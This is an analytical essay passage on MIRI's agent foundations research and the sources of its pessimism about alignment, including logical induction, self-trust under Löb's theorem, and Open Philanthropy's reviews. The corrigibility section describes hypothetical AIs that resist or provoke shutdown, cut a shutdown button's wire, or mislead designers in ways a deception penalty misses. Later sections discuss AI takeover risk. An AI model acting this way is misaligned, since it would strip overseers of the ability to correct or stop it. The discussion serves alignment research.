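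MIRI also kept its researchers on agent foundations, which it had considered harder to speed up, so it hadn't turned against slow research in general. The plans it was considering included housing a wider variety of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, and carrying ideas from the 2017 program forward in another form. Its leaders were pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others, but they said this wasn't new.

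The staff's choices are harder to interpret. Some left, and MIRI said this was because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others moved to different experiments, and a few tried to save the program. Their attempt suggests that MIRI's researchers did not generally consider the theory worthless.

The failed-agenda explanation is much stronger than strategic pessimism for this first retreat. The program was too slow by a standard MIRI set at the start. Soares still had some hope in the theory and might well have continued if he had had several more decades, but that is true of many projects that miss their deadlines. It is still unknown whether the direction was also wrong. Soares could not tell in 2020, even with access to all of the work, and people outside MIRI still lack the code, the proofs and a record of what the researchers tried.

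## Had the agent foundations research failed?

MIRI's leaders did not apply their verdict on the 2017 program to agent foundations. Much of that older work is public, so outsiders can compare it with what MIRI set out to do.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asks how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make the AI cooperate when its makers correct their own mistakes. It lists fourteen technical problems on which Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could make progress right away. They were less sure that anyone could solve these problems completely, and claimed only that progress would make it easier to align advanced AI later. They also accepted the risk that the work might be irrelevant.

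Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't determine what comes next. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal chess machine that would lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree, then work backwards from the ends of the branches to the best move. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal method can say what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but argued that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes could kill people.

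*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes an email in which Yudkowsky gave a rough scale for measuring progress. At the start, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch. Researchers make progress when they turn the joke into a precise open problem, and more when they solve that problem for a machine with unlimited computing power. Much later, they find a solution that works with the machine learning methods in use by then. On this scale, agent foundations could make progress for years without producing anything an engineer could use.

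### Probabilities for mathematics

Probability theory handles uncertainty about a hidden coin well, but it handles uncertainty about arithmetic badly. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10 percent. An AI predicting what a long computer program will do, including its own, is in the same position, because it may know every line of the code and still not know the result.

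*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) approached this problem by treating probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. Traders buy and sell these shares at prices set by the reasoner, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy for each day in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

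Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for digits far into π, and each share pays a dollar if the statement is true. A simple trader can sell one share in each statement. About one in ten statements is true, so the trader pays out 10 cents a share on average and keeps the other 10. If the reasoner never lowered its price, the trader's profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to price the shares at about 10 cents, even though it can't calculate the digits in time.

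*Logical Induction* includes a proof that a computer program can meet this standard. In outline, the program combines the efficient traders into a single firm, limits what each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the more general result that such a program exists for any process that supplies the theorems. Many other good properties follow from this single standard. A logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements long before it could prove those statements, and its beliefs become consistent in the limit. It also learns its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

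Logical induction was a real advance on one of the fourteen problems. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a satisfactory method of assigning starting probabilities to logical statements, one that a limited reasoner could at least approximate. One attractive proposal turned out to be impossible for any computer to approximate. By early 2016 MIRI had one method that respected logical relations between statements and another that learned statistical patterns, but the simplest versions of the two were incompatible. Logical induction came out of attempts to combine their advantages.

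Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless called their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power and can't identify which questions are worth working on. Its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor guarantees of how soon, and this matters because safety depends on what a machine does in the time it has. A reviewer of an earlier MIRI paper had already pointed out that a system can satisfy a long-run guarantee and still assign certainty now to something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation.

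Soares answered a similar complaint by saying that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing theories of ideal learning couldn't be computed at all, so he counted even an extremely slow program as progress. On Yudkowsky's scale, logical induction solved a large part of the problem for a machine with practically unlimited computing power.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that can rewrite its own program needs some reason to trust the new version. Imagine an operating system that may change any of its code but must never overwrite a certain file. If the system could work out in advance everything an improved version would do, the new version wouldn't be any smarter. It needs a general argument that the new version will be safe because it will act only after proving that the action won't overwrite the file, and whatever it proves is true.

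The trouble lies in "whatever it proves is true". Let T be the mathematical system that both versions use for their proofs. To approve its successor, the old version must prove, within T, that

if T proves φ, then φ is true

for every relevant statement φ. Löb's theorem implies that whenever T can prove this about some φ, T can already prove φ itself. If T could prove it about every φ, it could prove that every action was safe, and also that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't vouch for all of its own proofs. The old version could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would then need a still weaker one for the next generation, and eventually there would be little left to reason with.

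*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied this obstacle using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial solution inside HOL, a logic that mathematicians and programmers use for computer-checked proofs. Their method can support any chosen number of generations, but each generation requires assuming that another enormous infinite set exists. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert called the work an important milestone and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

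The expert also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and didn't seem to have built a working proof checker inside the logic. Soares agreed, and said the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. He also didn't think adding a fixed number of generations solved the underlying problem. Nobody at MIRI planned to run an AI that did nothing but prove theorems. He regarded the obstacle as a symptom of a wider gap in the theory of how a reasoner can think about itself.

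Probability may offer a way around Löb's theorem, since humans usually trust themselves without proving that they are right. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, but an agent also has to trust its successor's choices. Soares said in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem. Twelve years after the first paper on tiling, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still described serious obstacles to the logical approach, and offered a sketch of basic results for agents that choose by weighing probabilities.

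### Accepting correction

Soares and Fallenstein used "corrigibility" for reasoning that would lead an AI to accept correction because it might be flawed in ways it can't see. Their simplest test case was a shutdown button. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, but shouldn't try to make them press it or stop them from pressing it.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 100 to finishing its task and 10 to shutting down. It has a reason to keep people away from its shutdown button. If its designers raise the value of shutting down to 150, it has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making the AI indifferent between the two outcomes. The designers add a bonus for shutting down equal to the difference, here 90, so that the AI expects 100 either way.

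This removes the reason to fight over the button, but it gives the AI no reason to keep the button working. If cutting the button's wire made the task go slightly better, so that finishing it was worth 101, the bonus would rise to 91 and the AI would expect 101 either way, so it would cut the wire. For the same reason, it wouldn't bother to make sure that any helper programs it built shut down too.

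Other simple ideas failed. An AI that learned its values from people might still resist changes to a faulty learning procedure. If its designers penalized deception, it could look for ways to mislead them that their definition of deception didn't cover. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein called indifference a partial solution, and two years later Yudkowsky said Armstrong's original proposal had "completely failed to work". He still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who had studied the proposal would know not to build a powerful AI without fixing the proposal's flaws. On his scale, MIRI had turned the joke about the off switch into an exact problem but had not yet solved it.

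MIRI's researchers also developed new ways to describe agents and their choices. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of the procedure it runs, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the line between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI considered Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of 2020.

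### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy ran an unusually thorough review to decide how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five, four of them about logical uncertainty. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student, assessed the four results that had been written up. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei also assessed them. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

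The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also concluded, particularly tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

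Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Even the smaller grant was partly a reward for MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

The review is better evidence about MIRI's typical papers than about its best one. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after hearing a presentation. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favored newer staff, to learn what additional hires might contribute. Soares had predicted a lukewarm response. He gave one of the logical uncertainty papers a 20 percent chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer and another only 8 percent. He said that neither was very compelling alone and that the interesting part was how they related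 to each other.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the research, but MIRI also had no quick way to show outsiders that it was on the right track. Christiano had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic, which lends some support to MIRI's claim that the work took time to appreciate.

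A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A leading machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it was now more confident that the research had at least a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

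### Ideal agents and neural networks

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design" in 2017. This was MIRI's name for the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete, principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He agreed that existing ideal theories had real gaps and that some design mistakes in a powerful AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that filling the gaps would help people avoid the mistakes.

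Dewey's main evidence was that he knew of no similar theory that had helped with a working AI system. AIXI, a theory of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that it inspired them, but he couldn't find a case in which anyone had used AIXI, or any similarly complete theory, to predict, explain or fix a fault in such a system. He thought that if these theories were going to help with advanced AI, they should already have been of some use with simpler AI.

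The problem gets worse when engineers train a neural network instead of writing its reasoning by hand. They would have to approximate the ideal theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. They might also find that the theory's concepts don't match the network's. Dewey wrote that someone could perhaps describe a network as an approximation of ideal learning because it predicts its next input, without understanding any better how it works or how it might fail. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected to the work on Löb's theorem on related grounds, saying that future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb and use formal logic only when it was useful.

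Soares had already answered that objection. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that would fail even with unlimited computing power. The paradoxes of self-reference also arise in systems that don't prove theorems.

This reply depends on the idea that general problem-solving has a fairly simple structure, whatever kind of machine does it. Soares described the whole AI problem as a search. A function scores each action an AI could take next by how good the universe would be if the AI took that action, and the AI needs to find an action with a high score. It can't calculate the function exactly, so it needs a way to handle uncertainty about calculations. It also needs a decision theory to define what "if the AI took that action" means. Yudkowsky expected that any technique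 that eventually helped make a real AI safe would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that the more complicated mathematics around it wouldn't carry over.

In his response to Dewey, Soares said that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred to cite Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theories engineers use. He also said he wanted the theory early because he feared that AI developers would find their choices about how their systems reason very hard to reverse. The designers of the programming language C had made a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this small choice was still causing security flaws decades later.

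Soares's reply is effective against the claim that only theorem-proving machines need a theory of reasoning, but weaker against Dewey's point about approximation. Shannon's trees helped chess programmers because the programmers wrote the search themselves and knew where it was in the program. In a trained network, researchers would first have to find the part that does the searching, if there is one. A theory of ideal agents might tell them what to look for, but they would need other tools to find it.

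But the success of deep learning doesn't refute MIRI's original argument. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein warned that people might build superintelligence with methods they understood poorly, and they doubted that anyone could then align it. They never claimed that developers needed agent foundations to make AI capable. A better test is whether developers can align a very capable AI without agent foundations.

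Dewey thought they probably could. He favored training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and thought there was about a 75 percent chance that such research was more promising than MIRI's. Following Christiano, he argued that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that its user wouldn't approve of being killed, so training that gets human preferences roughly right might be enough to avoid disaster and allow later corrections. MIRI's leaders thought errors in training an advanced AI were much more likely to be disastrous. Developers have since made training on human examples and feedback a standard method, but they haven't shown that it will work on systems that can outwit the people who judge them.

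Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and those of Open Philanthropy's advisers. He expected alignment to be much harder without a principled understanding of how the AI reasons. He also thought basic research was more likely than the advisers believed to change which kind of advanced AI came first.

### Unsolved, but not a failure in every sense

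Agent foundations research did not solve alignment, so it failed by the most demanding standard. But Soares and Fallenstein had never promised a solution, and no rival program has found one. The lack of a solution would be a poor reason to close this program in particular.

The research did make progress. In 2013 nobody had a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements with anything like the properties of a logical inductor, and by the end of 2016 MIRI had published one. In July 2016, MIRI reported a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" in *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* and announced that about half of its research time would go to a new agenda on machine learning. It was therefore already moving effort away from agent foundations when that work was going especially well. The work on successors and shutdown buttons advanced more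 slowly. Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism were promising new ways to pose problems, which means that seven years after MIRI made research its priority, its theorists were still looking for the right concepts.

Agent foundations research was least successful at changing how people build AI. No leading developer has publicly credited logical induction or the tiling work with making one of its models safer. Soares hoped that basic research could affect which kind of AI came first, but that has not happened either.

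MIRI had more influence on which problems other people studied. Dewey noted in 2017 that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility and how to specify an AI's values. They and other AI researchers had shown much less interest in highly reliable agent design. Yudkowsky had expected something like this when he wrote that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough that others could see they were open.

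Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely thought so. It had still won few supporters among philosophers in general, so he accepted that a lack of supporters could reflect poor communication or MIRI's distance from academia. But he didn't think this fully explained why AI researchers were unenthusiastic, because the advisers he trusted most had studied the work in detail and were still unconvinced.

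Some people at MIRI remained proud of the research after the team had gone. In the discussion of the December 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave the personal view that the Agent Foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and had produced a lot of good research and many ideas that became basic to discussions of agency. The employee was more critical of other work, saying that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The praise comes from a colleague, however, and concerns the team's influence on how people think about agents more than on how they build them.

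Dewey's estimates show how much the direction of the research mattered. He gave a mature version of it about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about 10 percent once he allowed for the alternatives. The 20 percent figure estimates s, the chance that a finished theory is usable. If the deadline is 30 years away and the research takes 50 years on average, this gives the program a 9 percent chance of success, and a 50-year pause would raise that only to 16 percent. Dewey still wanted some of the work to continue, because few other funders would pay for it and he might be wrong. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this.

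His estimate of s also depended on the deadline. Much of his remaining hope for the research came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017, and he thought a resemblance was more likely if advanced AI came soon. Open Philanthropy's advisers had also been most doubtful in that case. As deep learning advanced, someone who shared their view would have had reason to give up on agent foundations both because there was less time to finish the theory and because the theory was less likely to apply to the AI people built. A shorter deadline could therefore have made the research look misdirected as well as late when MIRI ended its support for the team in June 2024, even if nothing had gone wrong in the research itself.

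## Did pessimism cause the retreat, or did failed research cause the pessimism?

The timing of MIRI's statements doesn't show that the failure caused the pessimism. MIRI published its bleakest statements from late 2021 onward, after it had given up the 2017 program, but people often publish a belief years after they form it. Before December 2020, MIRI's leaders already thought that AI was advancing quickly and that nobody else's research was likely to solve the problem. Their only new reason for pessimism that month was that their own research had stalled.

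### Old worries and a new failure

Yudkowsky thought alignment was hard long before MIRI failed at it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with present techniques would almost surely lead to human extinction. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier writes that most of the core argument dates from 2005 to 2008. In those years the institute was turning to community building and had little research whose failure could have made him pessimistic.

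By 2017 MIRI also had a low opinion of other AI projects. In that year's fundraising document, it argued that humanity would need a stable period to decide what it wanted before it could reach a good long-term future. Before that, someone would have to end the danger that any careless developer could build a lethal AGI, probably by using a limited AGI for a few feats of science and engineering. The developers of that AGI would need tight security, a commitment to the common good, enough of a lead to spend time on safety, and a good understanding of how their system solved problems. MIRI didn't believe that any existing project met all these conditions. It also expected most kinds of AGI to take years of extra work to align once they existed. MIRI's low expectations of other developers were then a reason to do its own research, which it hoped would help them choose a more manageable kind of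 AGI early on.

Soares may have expected a short future even earlier. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago and that he doesn't save because he expects AI to kill everyone first. That would date the decision to around 2016, but his explanation is weak evidence of what he believed then because he gave it a decade later.

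MIRI therefore already had these worries while it was hiring quickly and calling 2018 a great year, and it gave up the program only after the research disappointed.

### What the gloomy essays said about MIRI's own work

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the "gameboard" looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could hope for a miracle, meaning something that violated his understanding of the situation, and prepare to use it. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI looked back on this period and said the primary reason for its pessimism was that humanity understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human systems. It said there had been little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other researchers were avoiding the central difficulties or assuming them away. MIRI also expected such systems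 soon, but it didn't give the speed of AI progress as its primary reason.

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay followed on April 1, 2022. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky began by calling it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard". He said little about MIRI's own research beyond admitting that MIRI hadn't solved the problem and adding that it at least knew this. He was harsher about other people's research. He gave Paul Christiano's proposals no chance of working in time, and he thought Christopher Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks would at best let someone give a speculative warning. He also proposed measuring "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, doubling the odds counts for as much when they start at 1 in 1,000 as when they start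 at even, so people could still do worthwhile work when success was very unlikely.

Two months later he published "AGI Ruin", a list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster. Most are arguments about how powerful AI systems would behave, and don't depend on anything MIRI had tried. For example, engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. But in one item, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to bring the shutdown about. He took this as a sign that accepting correction is unnatural for any system that reasons about how to reach its goals. In this case, failed agent foundations research directly supported his belief that the whole problem was hard.

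In the essay, Yudkowsky also said that none of the difficulties would be impossible for human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thought that if a textbook arrived from a century in the future with the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He evidently believed that good ideas existed and nobody had found them. But a pause would give researchers only time, not the ability to retry after a fatal mistake, so someone who held this view could want a very long pause and still expect the work afterward to be dangerous.

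The timing of these essays makes MIRI's pessimism look more sudden than it was. In 2022 MIRI chose to publish more of its private thinking, including a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky that staff had wanted to release for years. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders had more time for this writing because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research. The research's failure therefore gave them time to describe their pessimism, some of which was much older.

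### "Too slowly"

That employee, almost certainly Rob Bensinger, was answering questions under the newly released draft in mid-2022. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to concentrate on. MIRI never announced their withdrawal from their own research, but his comment helps date it to mid-2022 or earlier, months before the release of ChatGPT.

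When a reader was surprised to hear that the research had failed, Bensinger replied that some of MIRI's work had borne fruit and some was still doing so. But the fruit was "being borne too slowly" for the leaders to think their research was on the critical path to human survival. They thought AGI was too near, given how fast these projects had progressed. Bensinger added that neither leader had reviewed his comment and that he might have some of their views wrong.

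This comment fits both explanations for MIRI's retreat, because research can be too slow only relative to a deadline. But the comment makes it less likely that MIRI thought the research was heading in the wrong direction, since people who believe that don't usually complain that the work is taking too long.

By Bensinger's account, the leaders also had not turned against slow research itself. Bensinger himself thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, even if it was no longer the best use of Yudkowsky's and Soares's time. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could later move to whichever worked best. In this respect he was more hopeful about research in general than about any program MIRI had.

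He complained that nearly all other researchers relied on optimistic assumptions. Some assumed that an AI's good behavior would carry over to new situations as reliably as its skills. If a project needs three such assumptions and each has a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is less than 3 percent. Bensinger preferred research that was unlikely to succeed but would help a lot if it did. To use invented numbers, a project with a 5 percent chance of finishing in time and an 80 percent chance of being usable has a 4 percent chance of success, while one that is 60 percent likely to finish but only 2 percent likely to be usable has a 1.2 percent chance. By this reasoning, MIRI could reject popular research that was making visible progress and still support an obscure theory that probably wouldn't be finished in time.

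Some theorists who worked on hard problems were less pessimistic than MIRI's leaders. In the same discussion, one who was building on infra-Bayesianism proposed that an AI could work out what people want by identifying the programs, including human minds, that were already running before it was switched on. The AI would gain nothing by manipulating or killing people, because that couldn't change what their minds had computed beforehand. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely hard to learn human wishes from data gathered while an AI was still too weak to be dangerous, and then rely on the result when the AI faced unprecedented choices. The theorist agreed that the problem was tricky but thought it was probably tractable, and expected a lot of progress on alignment before anyone knew how to build AGI.

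### GPT-4 and a nearer deadline

OpenAI released ChatGPT, initially running on GPT-3.5, in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. MIRI said these models impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Staff already expected AGI soon, but some now found it more plausible that people could build a lethal AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. MIRI thought AGI might well be only a few years away, and that a wait of 30 years or more no longer seemed likely.

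These answers are earlier than MIRI's 2017 forecast, but perhaps not by much. In 2017 its senior staff saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist in 2035. If that meant at least 50 percent, their median date was at least 18 years away. By 2023 the researchers' median was nine years away. The remaining time had therefore shrunk by at least nine years, six of which were the years between the two forecasts. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts came from different groups and the earlier one was vague, but it shows how a theory program can run short of time even if its leaders hardly change their forecast.

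In his March 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that people had needed more than 60 years to bring AI from a first idea to its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. Research that takes 30 years on average has a 26 percent chance of finishing within nine, if the chance of success is the same every year. Yudkowsky was far less hopeful than that, so a near deadline alone can't explain his pessimism. He must also have thought that the work would take much longer than 30 years or that existing research was not leading to a solution.

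GPT-4 came too late to explain why MIRI dropped the 2017 program or why its leaders withdrew from their own research. It could have influenced MIRI's change of priorities in 2023 and its separation from the Agent Foundations team in June 2024. In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said technical research stopped being its main focus around 2022. That timing is consistent with MIRI having lost its research plan before the new models increased its alarm.

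### Was MIRI too sure that alignment is hard?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime critic of MIRI, thought it had gone from one kind of overconfidence to another. In 2011 he argued that people should enhance human intelligence before trying to build AGI, and objected that MIRI was too sure it could quickly work out both how to build AGI and how to align it. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares agreed with him about enhancement, but he doubted that anyone could know so far in advance how hard alignment was.

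Dai estimated that there was about a 50 percent chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment and, even if alignment succeeded, about a 50 percent chance of losing it in some other way. Together these estimates imply about a 75 percent chance of disaster, which he thought more than justified a pause. But he worried that if MIRI campaigned on an exaggerated claim, its mistake could discredit everyone who wanted a pause.

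The swing that Dai described is what we would expect if failure had caused much of the pessimism. Someone who expects to solve a problem quickly and then gets stuck has to lower their expectations a lot, and can easily lower them too far. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay written after "death with dignity", says that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology, and that he hadn't obviously learned from the apparent mistakes. It recommends giving his estimates no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. A poor forecasting record is a good reason to trust his confidence less, but it can't show that alignment is easy.

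In the discussion under MIRI's 2024 strategy update, a longtime participant feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress over the next few years, even if the progress wasn't real. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects too. The employee added that Soares might be less surprised by a breakthrough than Yudkowsky, and that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. But the employee was comfortable relying on the claim that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would have been much less keen on government intervention without it.

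When people told Yudkowsky he might be wrong, he agreed that he was certainly wrong about something. But he compared alignment to building a first rocket, where an engineer's mistakes probably won't make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. The comparison works for someone who already has a detailed design, because most unplanned changes to a working machine make it worse. It works less well for someone guessing in advance how hard the project will be, because some of the problems they imagine may never occur.

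*Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* notes that people have often called something impossible, or centuries away, because they didn't know how to do it. It argues that to avoid this error, pessimists must either allow for a wide range of difficulty or know the subject very well. The essay adds that if people got a few specific things right, they could use AGI to help with the harder parts. MIRI's 2017 plan similarly relied on a limited AGI to buy time for the larger problem.

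The critic who compared alignment researchers to physicists looking for the ether wanted more people to develop their own approaches. The critic thought alignment could be solved within ten years, because conceptual work can seem from outside to be going nowhere until it suddenly succeeds. Einstein, for instance, published special relativity and his theory of light quanta in a single year. The critic admired Yudkowsky's early philosophical writing but suspected that it contained some basic mistakes, and worried that MIRI treated its own concepts as correct and so concluded that further work was doomed. Bensinger's wish for hundreds of different approaches shows that MIRI staff already agreed with part of this two years earlier. The critic and MIRI staff disagreed about what the existing failures proved. A few famous breakthroughs are weak evidence of how often sudden breakthroughs happen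 to people working under a deadline.

The same critic complained of a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" that might discourage people from trying. If MIRI's pessimism kept newcomers away, it could have been partly self-fulfilling, because fewer people would have looked for the ideas that MIRI said were missing. MIRI replied, in effect, that giving up and pretending to have better odds would both be mistakes. Nobody has measured how many people MIRI's statements drove out of research or drew into it.

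In June 2022, two weeks after "AGI Ruin", Paul Christiano made the most detailed case against Yudkowsky's view of research. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky moved too easily from claiming that people must succeed on the first critical attempt to claiming that they could learn little from earlier experiments. He also thought Yudkowsky tended to dismiss a whole line of research because one version of it wouldn't work, even though future researchers could choose a better one. "AGI Ruin" had already answered the first point by arguing that lessons from weak systems might stop holding just as the systems became dangerous. It addressed the second less fully. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter still complained that Yudkowsky had been "maximally pessimistic about all possible technical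 approaches", presumably because of detailed intuitions that he hadn't put into words.

Later events have favored Yudkowsky more clearly on the speed of AI than on the difficulty of alignment. In an earlier debate, he gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave 8 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both men equally should therefore now favor Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress by about two to one, a modest change. Another commenter on the 2026 reassessment thought that nobody had predicted the course of AI precisely, and that Christiano had come closer than Yudkowsky.

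Christiano has since become much more worried about time. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He and MIRI's leaders now agree that more time is badly needed. But someone can want more time because they think the research is promising but might not be finished soon enough, so his change of view doesn't settle their old argument about whether the research can work.

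In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher now at Anthropic, also judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. MIRI's leaders could agree with him about current models without changing their minds, since they had always been concerned with systems more capable than their makers.

### The leaders in 2026

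MIRI's stated timelines have shortened only slightly in recent years. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Gioino reports that in October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity doesn't have another decade at more than 50 percent. Someone who accepted the 2023 poll's median of 2032 and expected AGI to be lethal soon after it arrived would already have said much the same.

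He does not consider the outcome inevitable. He compares the situation to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, in which he would be confident of the result without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. His confidence comes mainly from the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence, not from a forecast of any particular event. When an interviewer asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the supply chain for computer chips and stop selling them, and he didn't mention alignment research.

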